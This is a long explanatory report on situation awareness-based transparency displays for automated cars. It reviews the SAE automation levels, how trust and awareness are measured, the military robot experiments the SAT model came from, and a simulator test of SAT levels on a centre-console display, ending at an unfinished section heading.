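# Situation Awareness-Based Transparency in Automated Vehicle Displays

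## How drivers share control with an automated car

An automated car steers, brakes and accelerates by itself for some or all of a journey, usually with a person in the driver's seat. That person can see the road but can't directly see what the car has detected or what it will do next. A display can show them. Researchers use the word transparency for how well an interface lets a user understand a machine's intent, reasoning, performance and future plans. One model for designing such displays, situation awareness-based agent transparency (SAT), came out of military robotics in 2014 and sorts the information a machine can give its user into three levels. Researchers have since built and tested car displays based on it. How useful the information is depends on what the person has to do with it.

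### The driver's duty at SAE Levels 2, 3 and 4

The usual scale for driving automation comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from SAE International, an association of engineers. It runs from SAE Level 0, no automation, to SAE Level 5, automation that works wherever a competent person could drive. The levels differ in who does which part of the driving.

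At SAE Level 2, the system steers and controls speed, while the driver watches for hazards, reacts to them, and corrects the system when it goes wrong. A system can miss a hazard and give no warning (a silent failure) and still meet the definition of Level 2. The driver has the same duties even when the software is more capable. *Mercedes Is Bringing Hands-Free Driving To Certain U.S. Highways In 2027* (DeMattia) describes a Mercedes system that can drive a whole city trip. Mercedes classes it as Level 2, so the driver must watch the road throughout with hands on the wheel.

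At SAE Level 3, the system does all the driving, but only within set limits, such as slow traffic on a motorway. The driver need not watch the road and can turn to a non-driving task. When the car nears its limits or detects an internal fault, it issues a takeover request, and the driver must respond. The SAE standard calls for enough warning for the driver to respond properly, but does not specify how many seconds. The driver must also react to an obvious mechanical failure, such as a broken suspension part, even without a request.

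When an SAE Level 4 system reaches its limits and nobody takes over, it brings the car to a safe state, for instance by pulling over and stopping. The person in the driver's seat is a passenger while the system is on, and may be asleep. The car can still prompt the passenger to resume driving, for example when the motorway ends, but safety does not depend on the passenger doing so.

Two details of SAE International's standard matter for displays. First, a level describes a feature, not a car, so a driver can go through several roles in one trip and can lose track of the current one. Second, a role is defined by what the design expects of people, regardless of what they actually do. Someone who texts behind the wheel while using a Level 2 feature still counts as its supervisor.

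An icon that signals poor detection of the lane markings has different uses at different levels of automation. It gives a Level 2 supervisor a reason to grip the wheel now, though the supervisor may come to read a missing icon as permission to relax. A Level 3 standby driver can use it as early notice to put the phone down, provided that it can catch the eye of someone looking at a phone. It may reassure or worry a Level 4 passenger, who has no need to act on it. A result from one of these roles therefore may not apply to another.

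Experiments do not always keep the driver's roles at Levels 2 and 3 separate. In *Towards Context-Aware Modeling of Situation Awareness in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Avetisyan, Yang and Zhou (2024) simulated an SAE Level 3 car and told participants that it might fail to detect an obstacle. In one of their two drives, it did. A driver who knows this could happen has some reason to supervise, even at Level 3. *Human-Vehicle Interaction to Support Driver's Situation Awareness in Automated Vehicles*, a systematic review of 37 papers by Capallera, Angelini and colleagues, includes an example of the opposite mismatch. The reviewers counted one experiment on a "Level 2" car as Level 3 because its participants had to work on another task during the drive.

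### Situation awareness

Situation awareness is a person's perception of what is around them, understanding of what it means, and projection of what comes next. This definition comes from Mica Endsley, a human factors researcher who first developed it for aviation. Capallera and colleagues find that researchers use her three-part model more than any other. Endsley calls the parts levels, but "stages" is less likely to confuse readers in a field that already has SAE Levels and the levels of the SAT model.

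Suppose a car is driving itself at 100 km/h behind another car. The lead car swerves into the next lane, revealing a stopped truck 80 metres ahead.

- **Perception:** the driver notices the swerve and sees the truck.
- **Comprehension:** the driver grasps that the truck is stationary and in the car's own lane, and that this explains the swerve.
- **Projection:** the driver expects a collision in a little under three seconds unless the car brakes or changes lane.

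A driver can fail at any stage. One who is reading may never see the truck, and one who looks up late may see it but mistake it for slow traffic. A third may understand the scene perfectly but wrongly assume that the car is about to brake. This last mistake concerns the automation and is specific to shared control. The driver has to keep track of both the traffic and how the car interprets it, and watching the road more closely does little to help with the latter.

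### Trust, reliance and calibration

Trust is the driver's expectation that the automation will handle a situation in which the driver could get hurt if it fails. This attitude differs from reliance, which is the behaviour of leaving the automation in control. Trust and reliance often go together, but a participant in an experiment may distrust the automation and leave it on because the experimenter asked them to, while another may trust it and take the wheel out of boredom.

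Calibrated trust is high where the automation is reliable and low where it is not. If the car in the truck scene brakes well for moving traffic but often misses stationary vehicles, a driver with calibrated trust relaxes behind the lead car and becomes alert the moment it swerves. A driver who overtrusts keeps reading. A distrustful driver makes the opposite error, braking by hand every time the lead car slows, and loses most of the benefit of the automation.

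A display therefore does not improve anything merely by raising trust. If the automation in an experiment never fails, the results can hardly show that drivers trusted it more accurately, only that they trusted it more. To test accuracy, the experimenter has to vary how reliable the car is and check whether drivers' trust changes with it.

Drivers can also become less aware as they trust the automation more, so a display that leaves them a little uneasy could be working well. Capallera and colleagues suggest that overconfidence in the automation is associated with poor situation awareness, while drivers with too little confidence may be more aware from constant monitoring but also more tired and stressed. Avetisyan and colleagues describe a similar pattern in earlier research, where drivers who see the system as reliable may grow less vigilant, and a failure can make them attentive again.

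### How studies measure awareness, trust, workload and takeovers

Nearly all the evidence comes from simulators. Of the 37 papers in the review by Capallera and colleagues, 30 report an experiment. About four-fifths of these experiments used a fixed-base simulator (a seat and screens that do not move), and only two used a real car, with a hidden human playing the part of the automation. The experiments had an average of 33 participants, whose average age was about 30. Other research the reviewers cite found that simulator motion changes how people take over control, so results from fixed-base simulators may not transfer to the road.

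The two most common tools for measuring situation awareness are the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) and the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART). With SAGAT, the experimenter freezes the simulation and asks the participant about the scene. In the truck example, the questions might be what was in the lane ahead, whether it was moving, and what would have happened next, one for each of Endsley's stages. The answers are either right or wrong, which is a major strength of the method. But the freeze breaks the participant's immersion, captures only a single moment, tests memory along with awareness, and can't be done on a real road.

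SART asks people to rate their own awareness after the drive. In its short form, the score is their understanding of the situation plus the attention they had available, minus the attention the situation demanded. (Avetisyan and colleagues describe SART as a rating by trained observers, but the driving studies in the review used it as a self-rating.) It is inexpensive and does not interrupt the drive. Its basic flaw is that a driver who never saw a truck does not know they missed it. Endsley and co-workers, cited by Capallera and colleagues, compared the two methods and found that SART scores tracked people's confidence in their awareness.

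Some researchers have tried to track drivers' awareness as it changes. An in-car app called DAZE, which works on real roads, asks drivers to press a button to confirm whether an event on its map, such as an accident or roadworks, is still there. Avetisyan and colleagues had participants rate their own awareness from 0 to 3 every 30 seconds, then trained a model to predict the ratings from eye movements, heart rate, skin conductance and personal characteristics. With usable data from 44 people, the predictions fit the ratings well, with a correlation of 0.78, but any errors in how participants judged their own awareness carry over into the model.

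Researchers measure trust directly with questionnaires, most of which collect one rating for a whole drive. But trust changes with the situation, so a single rating can hide the fact that a driver trusted the car on the open road and not at all near pedestrians. Researchers developed newer scales, such as the Situational Trust Scale for Automated Driving, for this reason. They also measure trust indirectly, through behaviour. If a driver looks at the road less and scores higher on a non-driving task, they may infer more trust. Both signs are ambiguous. Glances at the road are also used as evidence of perception, the first stage of situation awareness, so a long look ahead might mean distrust, good awareness, or just an interesting road. A high task score can come from trust, a display that was easy to follow, or skill at the task.

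Workload is the mental effort a task demands. The standard measure is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a self-rating on six scales that include mental demand, time pressure and frustration. Ten of the experiments in the review used it. A rating at the end of a drive combines the calm minutes with the few seconds of a takeover, when demand can jump. It also doesn't show how much of the effort came from the display, which is a problem when a study is testing whether the display adds to workload. A low score isn't always good, because monotonous monitoring makes drivers drowsy.

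A takeover occurs when the driver resumes manual control, whether or not the car requested it. The simplest measures are whether the driver avoided the hazard and how long they took to respond. If nearly everyone avoids the hazard, the first measure barely distinguishes one takeover from another. Response time can mislead because a driver who grabs the wheel and brakes hard responds quickly but endangers the car behind. Researchers therefore also record how smoothly drivers steer and brake and how close they come to a collision.

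How soon drivers take over and how sharply they then steer or brake can depend on different things. In *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Liang, Kästle and colleagues (2025) put 57 drivers through nine takeovers each in a fixed-base simulator, varying the traffic and the difficulty of a memory task. The takeover request came seven seconds before the car would have hit a crash scene ahead. Using 466 usable takeovers, they first predicted each aspect of performance from only the drivers' characteristics, such as age, experience and driving style. Adding measures of situation awareness cut the typical prediction error by 9% for how soon drivers pressed the button to take control and by 10% for how soon they looked at the road, but made no significant difference to predictions of how sharply they steered, accelerated or braked. Measures of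 spare capacity, roughly the driver's ability minus the demands of the task, cut the errors for steering, acceleration and braking by 10 to 14%.

If that pattern is causal, a display that improves awareness but takes effort to read could make takeovers faster but rougher. The experiment can't show whether it is causal, because the display was not varied and drivers rated their own capacity after each takeover. Someone who had just braked hard may have given a low rating for that reason. The setting also makes reaction times look better than they would be in everyday use. Each request came 30 to 60 seconds into a session designed to test takeovers, so drivers had much more reason to expect one than a commuter an hour into a film would.

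### Where the information appears

Four kinds of visual display recur in the experiments. The instrument cluster is the panel behind the steering wheel, where drivers already look for their speed. The centre console screen sits between the front seats and has room for a map or a picture of the surrounding traffic, but reading it means looking away from the road. A head-up display projects text and icons onto the windshield or just above the dashboard, where the driver can read them with little eye movement. An augmented-reality overlay also uses the windshield and aligns its graphics with the scene outside. In the truck example, a cluster or head-up display might show a warning icon, a console screen might show a truck-shaped block in the car's lane, and an overlay could draw a box around the truck.

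About 35% of the 37 papers in the review by Capallera and colleagues put information on the windshield, 30% on the centre console and 11% behind the steering wheel. Twenty used vision alone, and most of the others added sound to a visual display or relied on sound or vibration. Seventeen reported a significant benefit for awareness. The designs, tasks and measures differed so much that the reviewers declined to recommend any particular display. They also quickly checked papers from 2020 to 2022 and found growing interest in augmented reality, but the overlays existed only in simulations or on prerecorded video. In those settings the graphics can line up exactly with the objects they mark, while a real windshield display has to keep them aligned as the car and the driver's head both move.

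## The three-level transparency model and its origins in military robotics

The SAT model is a way of sorting the information a display could show. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) set it out in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, a US Army Research Laboratory technical report, with soldiers supervising robots in mind. These soldiers may have to watch several unmanned vehicles, each following a plan that software drew up, and decide whether to let a plan go ahead or step in. Earlier studies had found that operators sometimes doubted such software because they could not tell what it was doing or why. Drivers supervising automated cars have much the same problem and usually have less time to solve it.

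### Where the model comes from

In this literature, an agent is a robot or program that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions to achieve a goal. Chen and colleagues drew mainly on three earlier bodies of work to decide what an agent's interface should show.

The SAT model's three levels are based on perception, comprehension and projection, the three stages in Endsley's theory of situation awareness. The SAT levels describe what an interface shows about a machine, whereas Endsley's stages describe what a person knows about a situation.

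The model draws partly on a framework for building software agents that Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff published in 1995. The framework describes an agent by its beliefs, desires and intentions, which are technical terms for parts of a program and don't imply that it has a mind. Bhaskara's 2017 review for Australia's defence research agency, *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, explains beliefs as the information the agent holds about the world, desires as its goals, and intentions as the goals it has committed to. When the lead car swerves and reveals the stopped truck, the automated car's beliefs might include a stationary object in its lane. Its desires might include keeping up speed and avoiding a collision, and its intention might be to get past the truck in the next lane.

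The human factors researcher John Lee contributed the idea that operators need to know an automated system's purpose, process and performance before they can trust it appropriately. Purpose is what the designers built the system for. Process is how it works and whether that suits the current task. Performance is how reliable, predictable and capable it is. Lee wanted operators to see all three, along with their history, in a form simple enough not to overwhelm them.

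### What each level contains

SAT 1 covers what the agent is doing, including its current state, goals, intentions, proposed actions, and progress towards the goal. SAT 2 covers why the agent is doing it, including its reasoning and the constraints and affordances behind that reasoning. An affordance is a feature of the situation that makes an action possible or easier. SAT 3 covers what the agent predicts, including the consequences of its actions, the chance of success or failure, and the uncertainty in those predictions.

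A single map can show all three levels of transparency. Chen and colleagues describe a control interface for unmanned vehicles that provides SAT 1 information by drawing a proposed route as a dashed line, which becomes solid once the operator confirms the plan. Another design provides SAT 2 information by fading vehicles that lack the right equipment for the task, so the operator can see why the software did not choose the closest one. Wide margins around a projected path, to show that the vehicle may not follow it exactly, would be SAT 3.

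SAT 1 helps the driver perceive what the car is doing and planning to do. It draws on Endsley's first stage, perception, but her term refers to the driver's perception, so SAT 1 covers more than what the system perceives. For one of their military interfaces, Chen and colleagues include sensor feeds in SAT 1 alongside the current goal, each vehicle's role and the basic route. A car display that outlines a truck but doesn't show whether the car will brake, swerve or carry on therefore supplies only part of SAT 1. A driver who has seen the truck and wrongly assumes that the car is about to brake needs to know what the car will do.

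In Endsley's theory, each stage builds on the one before, so drivers cannot understand a truck they have not noticed. Chen and colleagues instead treat their levels as separate aspects of an agent, any of which a designer may leave out. They give the example of a decision under time pressure, for which the proposed action (SAT 1) and its projected outcome (SAT 3) may be enough. In the truck scene, the display might show an arrow into the next lane and a sign that the car will clear the truck, with no explanation.

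This is plausible, since a driver with under three seconds to spare can do little with an explanation. But a projection can mislead the driver because it carries over any errors in its inputs. If the car has not detected the truck, it will project a clear road, and nothing in the projection will look wrong. The military experiments could not show whether SAT 3 is useful without SAT 2 because they added the levels in order. A later experiment with a car display tested SAT 1 and SAT 3 without SAT 2.

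### Assigning a car's display items to levels

The definitions look tidy until someone has to apply them to actual graphics. The table below does so for the truck scene.

| Display item | Example | Level | Is the coding clear? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detected objects | Outlines around all nearby vehicles | SAT 1 | Mostly. If only the truck gets an outline, because the car is reacting to it, the outline also gives a reason (SAT 2). |
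| Planned path | A line curving into the next lane | SAT 1, as a proposed action | **Ambiguous.** The line also shows where the car should be in a few seconds (SAT 3). |
| Reason for braking | The words "stopped vehicle ahead" next to a brake icon | SAT 2 | Yes. The brake icon alone would be SAT 1. |
| Predicted conflict | A countdown to collision | SAT 3 | **Ambiguous.** A likely collision is often the reason for braking, and Chen and colleagues list risk under SAT 2. |
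| Confidence | A bar showing how certain the car is | SAT 3, if it concerns an outcome | **Ambiguous.** Confidence that the object is a truck concerns the present, not a prediction. |
| Past performance | A note that the car often misses stationary vehicles | SAT 2 or SAT 3 | **Ambiguous.** Chen and colleagues list it under both. |

The planned path is the hardest case to classify, and it matters for displays that reveal a failure without an alarm. More generally, two research teams can both report testing "SAT 3" after showing people quite different things, so comparing the graphics is safer than comparing the labels.

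### Accepting and overriding

Chen and colleagues expected transparency about the agent to calibrate the operator's trust, which would lead to better decisions about when to use the automation and so improve performance. They classified these decisions in a matrix, restated here with the corresponding terms from signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing how well people distinguish two kinds of event.

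| The automation is | The operator | Outcome | Signal detection term | Trust inferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | lets it act | Proper use | Hit | Calibrated |
| Right | overrides it or makes a wrong adjustment | Disuse | Miss | Distrust |
| Wrong | steps in and corrects it | Proper disuse | Correct rejection | Calibrated |
| Wrong | lets it act | Misuse | False alarm | Overtrust |
| Wrong | steps in but makes the wrong correction | Error | None | None |

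The last row is important for driving. A driver may see that the car has failed to detect the truck, grab the wheel and swerve into a vehicle alongside. The decision to intervene was right, and the display may have prompted it, but the driver still crashes.

The trust column needs some caution because one decision is weak evidence of how well a driver's trust is calibrated. A driver who always overrides the car will make the correct decision every time the car makes a mistake.

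A good display may lower trust, because someone who learns from it that the automation is unreliable should trust the automation less. Chen and colleagues write that "it is not expected that trust will increase with transparency."

A hypothetical example shows how much trust and calibration can differ. Suppose a car handles 90 of 100 events correctly. Driver A lets the car act in 88 of those 90 events and in 8 of the 10 failures. Driver B lets it act in 80 of the 90 and in 2 of the 10 failures.

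| | Driver A | Driver B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct actions accepted (of 90) | 88 | 80 |
| Failures accepted (of 10) | 8 | 2 |
| Total accepted (of 100) | 96 | 82 |
| Right decisions (of 100) | 90 | 88 |

Driver A relies on the car more, would probably report more trust, and makes more correct decisions overall, but also accepts four times as many of the car's failures. A's acceptance rate drops only from 98% when the car is right to 80% when it's wrong, while B's drops from 89% to 20%. The usual signal detection measure of how well a driver distinguishes the two cases is d′, the difference between the two rates after each is converted to a standard normal score. It is about 1.2 for A and 2.1 for B.

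Which driver does better depends on how harmful each type of mistake is. A accepts six more failures than B, and B makes eight more needless interventions than A. B therefore does better if accepting a failure is more than one and a third times as bad as intervening needlessly. On a motorway it is usually far worse, because accepting a failure can lead to a crash, while a needless intervention is often just unnecessary braking.

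### Watching a robot: the Autonomous Squad Member

The Army laboratory tested the model on displays for the Autonomous Squad Member, a simulated robot mule that carries supplies for soldiers on foot. Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, split 45 students into three equal groups and had them monitor the robot on a map through six scenarios. One group saw only the robot's current status, such as its battery and communications. Another also saw zones that would help or hinder the robot, such as rough ground or radio jamming. The last group saw those zones plus projected resource levels and uncertainty.

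The extra information made no clear difference to awareness. Average scores were 78%, 78% and 76% on four questions that all the groups had the information to answer. Workload did not differ either. Trust, scored out of a maximum of 77, rose only in the group with the middle display, from 57.2 to 60.7. The group with the most information started at 61.5 and ended at 60.1. The two groups therefore ended with similar levels of trust, and part of the middle display's apparent advantage may be due to their different starting scores.

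A redesigned interface gave a more encouraging result. Selkowitz, Lakhmani and colleagues (2016), in *Agent Transparency And The Autonomous Squad Member*, compared four displays and found that trust and awareness were best when participants had SAT 3 predictions on top of SAT 1 and SAT 2. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues (2018), in *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, give the details of a four-display experiment from the same project, in which each participant used every display:

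- SAT 1
- SAT 1+2
- SAT 1+2+3, with projections but no uncertainty
- SAT 1+2+3 with uncertainty

Participants answered SAGAT-style questions that tested their awareness. With projections on the display, they understood the robot's reasoning better than with SAT 1+2, and predicted its future state better than with either display that had fewer SAT levels. They also trusted the robot more. These effects were modest, with display type accounting for about 10% of the variation in trust ratings and 6% in comprehension. Adding uncertainty information brought no further gain, and trust fell slightly but not significantly. Workload was the same with every display.

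This experiment also shows how hard it is to separate the levels. Its SAT 1 display included the strongest current influence on the robot's reasoning, which belongs in SAT 2 by the model's definitions. Participants also never had to accept or override the robot, which is a bigger limitation for studying calibration.

### Judging a plan: the Mercado and Stowers experiments

Mercado and co-workers (2016) asked students to make decisions while directing a mixed group of unmanned vehicles to defend a military base. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues describe the experiment, as does Bhaskara. For each mission, the agent offered two plans and recommended one, sometimes wrongly. Participants saw the basic plan alone (SAT 1), the plan with the agent's reasons (SAT 1+2), or the plan and reasons with SAT 3 information added.

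According to Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues, participants made the best decisions with all three levels, accepting good recommendations and rejecting bad ones more accurately, with no increase in response time or workload. Trust in the agent's ability to suggest decisions also rose. Bhaskara reports that adding reasons raised the rate of correct acceptances by 11%, to 87%. Adding SAT 3 brought the rate to 89%, which was not a significant further gain. If both accounts are right, any benefit from SAT 3 came mostly from helping people reject bad plans, which matters more than accepting good ones when a failure would have serious consequences.

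Mercado's team used the label SAT 3 for statements of uncertainty, such as a warning that fog might affect a vehicle's speed in a way the agent could not predict. Stowers and co-workers then ran a similar experiment that separated projections from uncertainty. Performance was again highest when the display showed everything, including uncertainty, and workload again did not rise, but this time people took longer to respond. Bhaskara points out that the early report of this experiment omitted the statistics for correct acceptances, so it is hard to tell how much the uncertainty information added.

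Showing uncertainty information seems to help people who are choosing between plans, but it had no measurable effect on people monitoring the robot mule. This may be because the planners had a decision to use it in. The difference may also come from the displays, since the planners saw sentences and graphics while the robot's monitors saw faint shading around map icons. The experiments can't separate these two explanations.

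### Complacency: the RoboLeader experiments

In the military study most instructive for driving, more information made people perform worse. Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, put participants in charge of a simulated convoy made up of their own vehicle, a drone and an unmanned ground vehicle. Participants had to watch camera feeds for threats and answer messages from command while a program called RoboLeader recommended route changes. Over three missions it made 18 recommendations, 12 right and 6 wrong. Messages from command contained the information needed to spot the wrong ones.

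In the first experiment, 60 people took part in three groups of 20. One group received only recommendations. The medium group also got the reason, such as dense fog ahead. The high group got the reason and how old the information behind it was, such as one hour. None of the groups had information about hazards on the alternative route.

| Average per participant | No reasoning | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
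| Wrong recommendations accepted (of 6) | 3.25 | 1.14 | 2.65 |
| Right recommendations rejected (of 12) | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.75 |
| Correct decisions (of 18) | 14.1 | 15.7 | 14.7 |
| Trust rating (12 to 84) | 58.6 | 54.4 | 61.6 |

Wright and colleagues treated accepting a wrong recommendation as a sign of complacency. By that measure, giving a short reason reduced complacency by about two-thirds, but adding one more detail reversed most of that reduction. The differences in wrong acceptances were statistically significant. The medium group also made more correct decisions in total, but its advantage was of borderline significance over the group without reasons and not significant over the high group.

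The medium group accepted the fewest bad recommendations but reported the least trust, significantly less than the high group. This is similar to the hypothetical comparison of drivers A and B. Scoring the displays by trust alone would have ranked the high-reasoning display first.

Wright and colleagues suggest that the age of the information did harm because it was ambiguous. If a report of fog is four hours old, the fog may have cleared, which would be grounds for ignoring the recommendation, or it may still be there. A person who can't tell may just go along with the agent. Wright and colleagues also describe participants becoming overwhelmed, but ambiguity fits the data better. Overall workload did not differ between the groups, and the high group tended to report less time pressure and frustration than the medium group, which looks more like people who had stopped checking than people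 struggling to keep up.

Wright and colleagues treated the age of a report as additional SAT 2 information, but the 2014 report by Chen and colleagues uses an out-of-date weather report as an example of the limits on reliability that SAT 3 should convey. Chen and colleagues suggested colour-coding the reliability of each factor, so the operator would not have had to work out what "4 hours" implied. The result may therefore be stronger evidence against showing raw data that people have to interpret than against showing more information.

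In a second experiment, participants could see potential hazards on both routes. The agent's reasons now had little effect on complacency, and individual differences mattered more. According to Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues, people with a low tendency towards complacency, measured by questionnaire, outperformed the others when the agent gave reasons, and the reasons seemed to harm the more complacent people more than they helped anyone. If this carries over to cars, an explanation should be more useful to a driver who has been looking elsewhere and knows little about the scene than to one who is already watching the road.

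Timing limits the comparison. Once participants had acknowledged a recommendation, the simulation paused until they made up their minds. Traffic doesn't.

### Two-way transparency, and Lyons's rival model

The RoboLeader results suggest that the right amount of explanation depends on what the person already knows, and a fixed display cannot adjust to that. This was one reason Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues extended the model in 2018 to cover two-way communication. In this version, the human also conveys goals, reasoning and expectations to the agent, and both keep track of who is responsible for what.

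Their main example is a planning agent that reports the constraints behind its plan. The operator may know from an intelligence report that one of these constraints no longer matters, and can tell the agent to drop it. A comparable case, invented for this report, is a car that slows for roadworks on its map when the driver can see that the crew has gone. If the car displayed its reason for slowing, the driver would understand the slowdown and, given a way to dismiss that reason, could correct it.

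The 2018 version also describes how the levels affect one another. A change of plan alters the constraints the agent has to consider, which in turn alter its predictions. When a prediction fails, the agent has to plan again. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues illustrate this with a vehicle that sets off for a road sign, predicts that it will arrive, and gets stuck in a mud puddle. Its goal is now to get out of the mud, and its old reasons and predictions no longer apply. A display therefore has to update all the levels together. If it updates the car's planned action a second before the reason, it will briefly show the new action with the wrong explanation.

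Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues proposed this version based on experiments in which transparency was mainly from agent to human. They expected two-way communication to prevent information overload, but left testing this for later.

In some respects they were catching up with a rival. Joseph Lyons had published a model of transparency between humans and robots in 2013, a year before the SAT model. As Bhaskara describes it, Lyons divides the subject in two. Robot-to-human transparency covers what a person should know about the robot:

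- its purpose and how it sets about achieving it
- its current task, progress, abilities and tendency to make errors
- how it analyses information and reaches decisions
- how it senses its surroundings, and what it makes of them

Robot-of-human transparency covers what the robot should convey about the person, including its estimate of the person's state, such as fatigue or distress, and the division of labour between the two.

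Much of the first part of Lyons's model overlaps with the SAT model, but the differences are relevant to cars. Lyons puts the robot's sensing in its own category, which avoids the confusion over whether SAT 1 consists only of "what the car perceives". He also includes the division of labour between human and machine. A driver who has lost track of whether the car is at SAE Level 2 or Level 3 needs that information before any information about nearby trucks. However, his model has no separate category for prediction, so it is less useful for deciding whether drivers benefit from seeing what the car expects to happen next.

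### The 2022 review of 17 experiments

Results from a few test beds in one laboratory, with overlapping authors, are a narrow basis for a general model. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022) reviewed a broader set of experiments in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*. They searched for experiments from 2000 to January 2021 that compared degrees of transparency in safety-critical work, regardless of the transparency model used, and kept 17 of 1,575 papers. Nine were military, two concerned automated cars, and the others covered fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Eight used the SAT model and one used Lyons's.

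Nine of the 17 studies measured situation awareness. Some found an improvement, others found no effect, and the reviewers report none in which it got worse. In one study, awareness improved on SAGAT but not on the SART questionnaire, so the use of SART could explain some of the null results.

Workload rose in only two studies. In one, people looked at the display for longer at a time. In the other, the increase came mainly from the "physical demand" part of NASA-TLX, perhaps because participants had more text to read. In the remaining studies workload stayed the same or fell, contrary to Chen and colleagues' expectation that more information would mean more work. However, they had also suggested that an agent could offset some of the load by doing calculations for the operator.

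Performance depended on the person's job, and van de Merwe and colleagues sorted the studies accordingly.

| The person's job | Studies | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Respond to the agent's proposals | 6 | More correct acceptances and rejections in most of the studies that measured them, mixed effects on response time, no added workload |
| Supervise, and step in when needed | 5 | Moderately positive for awareness, workload and performance, with exceptions |
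| Only monitor | 6 | Unclear, with little data on performance |

In one of the exceptions, Skraaning and Jamieson ran three experiments with licensed nuclear plant operators. When they built information about the automation into the displays that operators already used for individual components, workload fell and responses were faster. When they showed the activities of a plant-wide agent on separate, dedicated screens, workload did not change, but operators detected fewer problems in the plant. The reviewers suggest that the separate screens drew attention away from the process itself. The type of automation also changed, so the screens may not fully explain the different results. Still, a console screen full of information about the car could draw a driver's attention away from the road in the same way.

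The reviewers had reservations about the evidence. Samples ranged from 10 to 176 people, and 12 of the studies used students or other non-experts. Only five studies measured awareness, workload and performance together. Reporting was too uneven for a statistical synthesis, so the reviewers inferred the overall positive trend by comparing the directions of results, which gives little idea of the size of the benefit. The review also left out trust, which the SAT model relies on to connect information with good decisions.

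An earlier review, summarised by van de Merwe and colleagues, was more critical of the models themselves. It found that attempts to validate them were largely incomplete or inconclusive, partly because researchers disagreed about which information belonged to which SAT level. Studies using the same model in similar settings had produced inconsistent results. In 2017, Bhaskara had reached a similar view of five early experiments. Information about reasoning generally improved performance, but the highest level of transparency was not always the best, and it remained unclear how much information to show and what type.

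All 17 experiments compared less information with more, and the most common design added the levels in sequence. If SAT 1+2+3 beats SAT 1+2 in such a design, the benefit might come from SAT 3 alone, from combining it with the reasons given in SAT 2, or from having more on the screen. In the two car experiments, participants only watched the vehicle drive and never had to intervene.

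## Testing the levels on a centre-console display

*The Impact of Transparency on Driver Trust and Reliance* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) is still the most direct test of the SAT model in a car. It used a simulated car to test whether drivers need the reasons for the car's actions (SAT 2). One group saw SAT 1 information, another saw SAT 1+3, and a third saw all three levels. The idea of leaving out SAT 2 came from Chen and colleagues' suggestion that the proposed action and its projected outcome may be enough under time pressure. If this holds in a car, designers can drop explanations when drivers have the least time to read them.

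### Six or twelve seconds from a stopped truck

Thirty-six licensed drivers aged 23 to 44 took part, 12 in each group. They sat in a fixed-base simulator with a laptop on their right in place of a centre console. The simulated car was at SAE Level 4, so it never prompted them to take over, and the experimenters told them that it was very reliable. Anyone who felt unsafe could still take over by pressing a button on the steering wheel. While the car drove, participants did a non-driving task on the laptop. A new digit appeared every 1.1 seconds, and they had to press a key whenever it matched the previous one.

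About 65 seconds into the drive, the vehicle in front changed lanes and revealed a truck standing diagonally across the road. The laptop beeped and replaced the digits with a bird's-eye animation of the participant's car and the vehicles around it. The SAT 1 version showed only what the car was doing. The SAT 1+3 version also showed how the event would unfold, and the full version added the reason for the manoeuvre. The car then changed lanes by itself and passed the truck. The digits returned and stayed on the screen until the car parked.

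Li and colleagues varied the urgency by changing how far from the truck the animation appeared. The car travelled at a constant 78 km/h, so the driver had about 6 seconds in the high-urgency drive, where the animation appeared at 130 metres, and about 12 seconds in the low-urgency drive, where it appeared at 260 metres. Every participant did both drives, in random order. The two times came from research on takeover requests, where about 6 seconds had been acceptable for drivers busy with another task and 12 seconds had been fairly comfortable.

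The event is based on a real crash, in which a car with driver assistance switched on was following another vehicle towards a stationary fire truck. The vehicle in front changed lanes, and the assisted car stayed in its lane, accelerated and hit the truck. In the simulator, the car always steered around the truck.

### What the three groups did

After each drive, participants rated their trust on the Situational Trust Scale for Automated Driving and their workload on scales for time pressure, mental load and stress. Li and colleagues also treated three behaviours as signs of reliance: doing well on the digit task, looking at the console instead of the road, and leaving the car in control.

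| Measure | SAT 1 | SAT 1+3 | SAT 1+2+3 | Difference between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (mean rank) | 18.71 | 45.21 | 45.58 | Significant |
| Digit task score (mean rank) | 58.63 | 80.25 | 78.63 | Significant |
| Workload (mean) | 84.12 | 78.22 | 100.64 | Not significant (p = .074) |
| Unrequested takeovers (of 24 drives) | 4 | 2 | 2 | Not significant |

The effect on trust was large. Judging by the ranks, a randomly chosen drive with either of the fuller displays had about an 87% chance of getting a higher trust rating than a randomly chosen SAT 1 drive. The same calculation gives only 64% for the digit task, where accuracy averaged about 96% at both urgency settings, so scores had little room to rise.

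Participants whose display showed projections also spent more of the drive looking at the console. Across all groups, people looked at it about 80% of the time, and the type of display accounted for about 9% of the variation. Because the task's digits were on that screen and changed every second or so, time spent looking at the console and task score measure nearly the same thing.

None of the measures differed significantly between the SAT 1+3 group and the full-display group. Nor did urgency have a significant effect on anything.

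The eight takeovers are too few to compare. Three happened in high-urgency drives with the SAT 1 display, and each of the other five combinations of display and urgency had one. Li and colleagues excluded two further participants, citing consistent manual driving and technical problems, so the results omit at least one person who clearly did not rely on the car.

The timing of the gaze and task results is also a problem. Li and colleagues took both measures before and after the animation in each drive. If the animation changed people's behaviour, the groups should have been alike before it and different afterwards. But the significant differences are for the two stages combined, and the gap in gaze between groups did not change significantly between stages. In the first minute of the first drive, nobody had yet seen the animation with the truck, because the practice session left out the hazard.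 Any difference between groups in that minute must come from the people in them. With 12 people per group, a few people in the SAT 1 group who habitually watch the road could be enough to produce a difference. The paper does not give separate results for that minute, and it includes no trust ratings from before the first drive.

### Counting each person more than once

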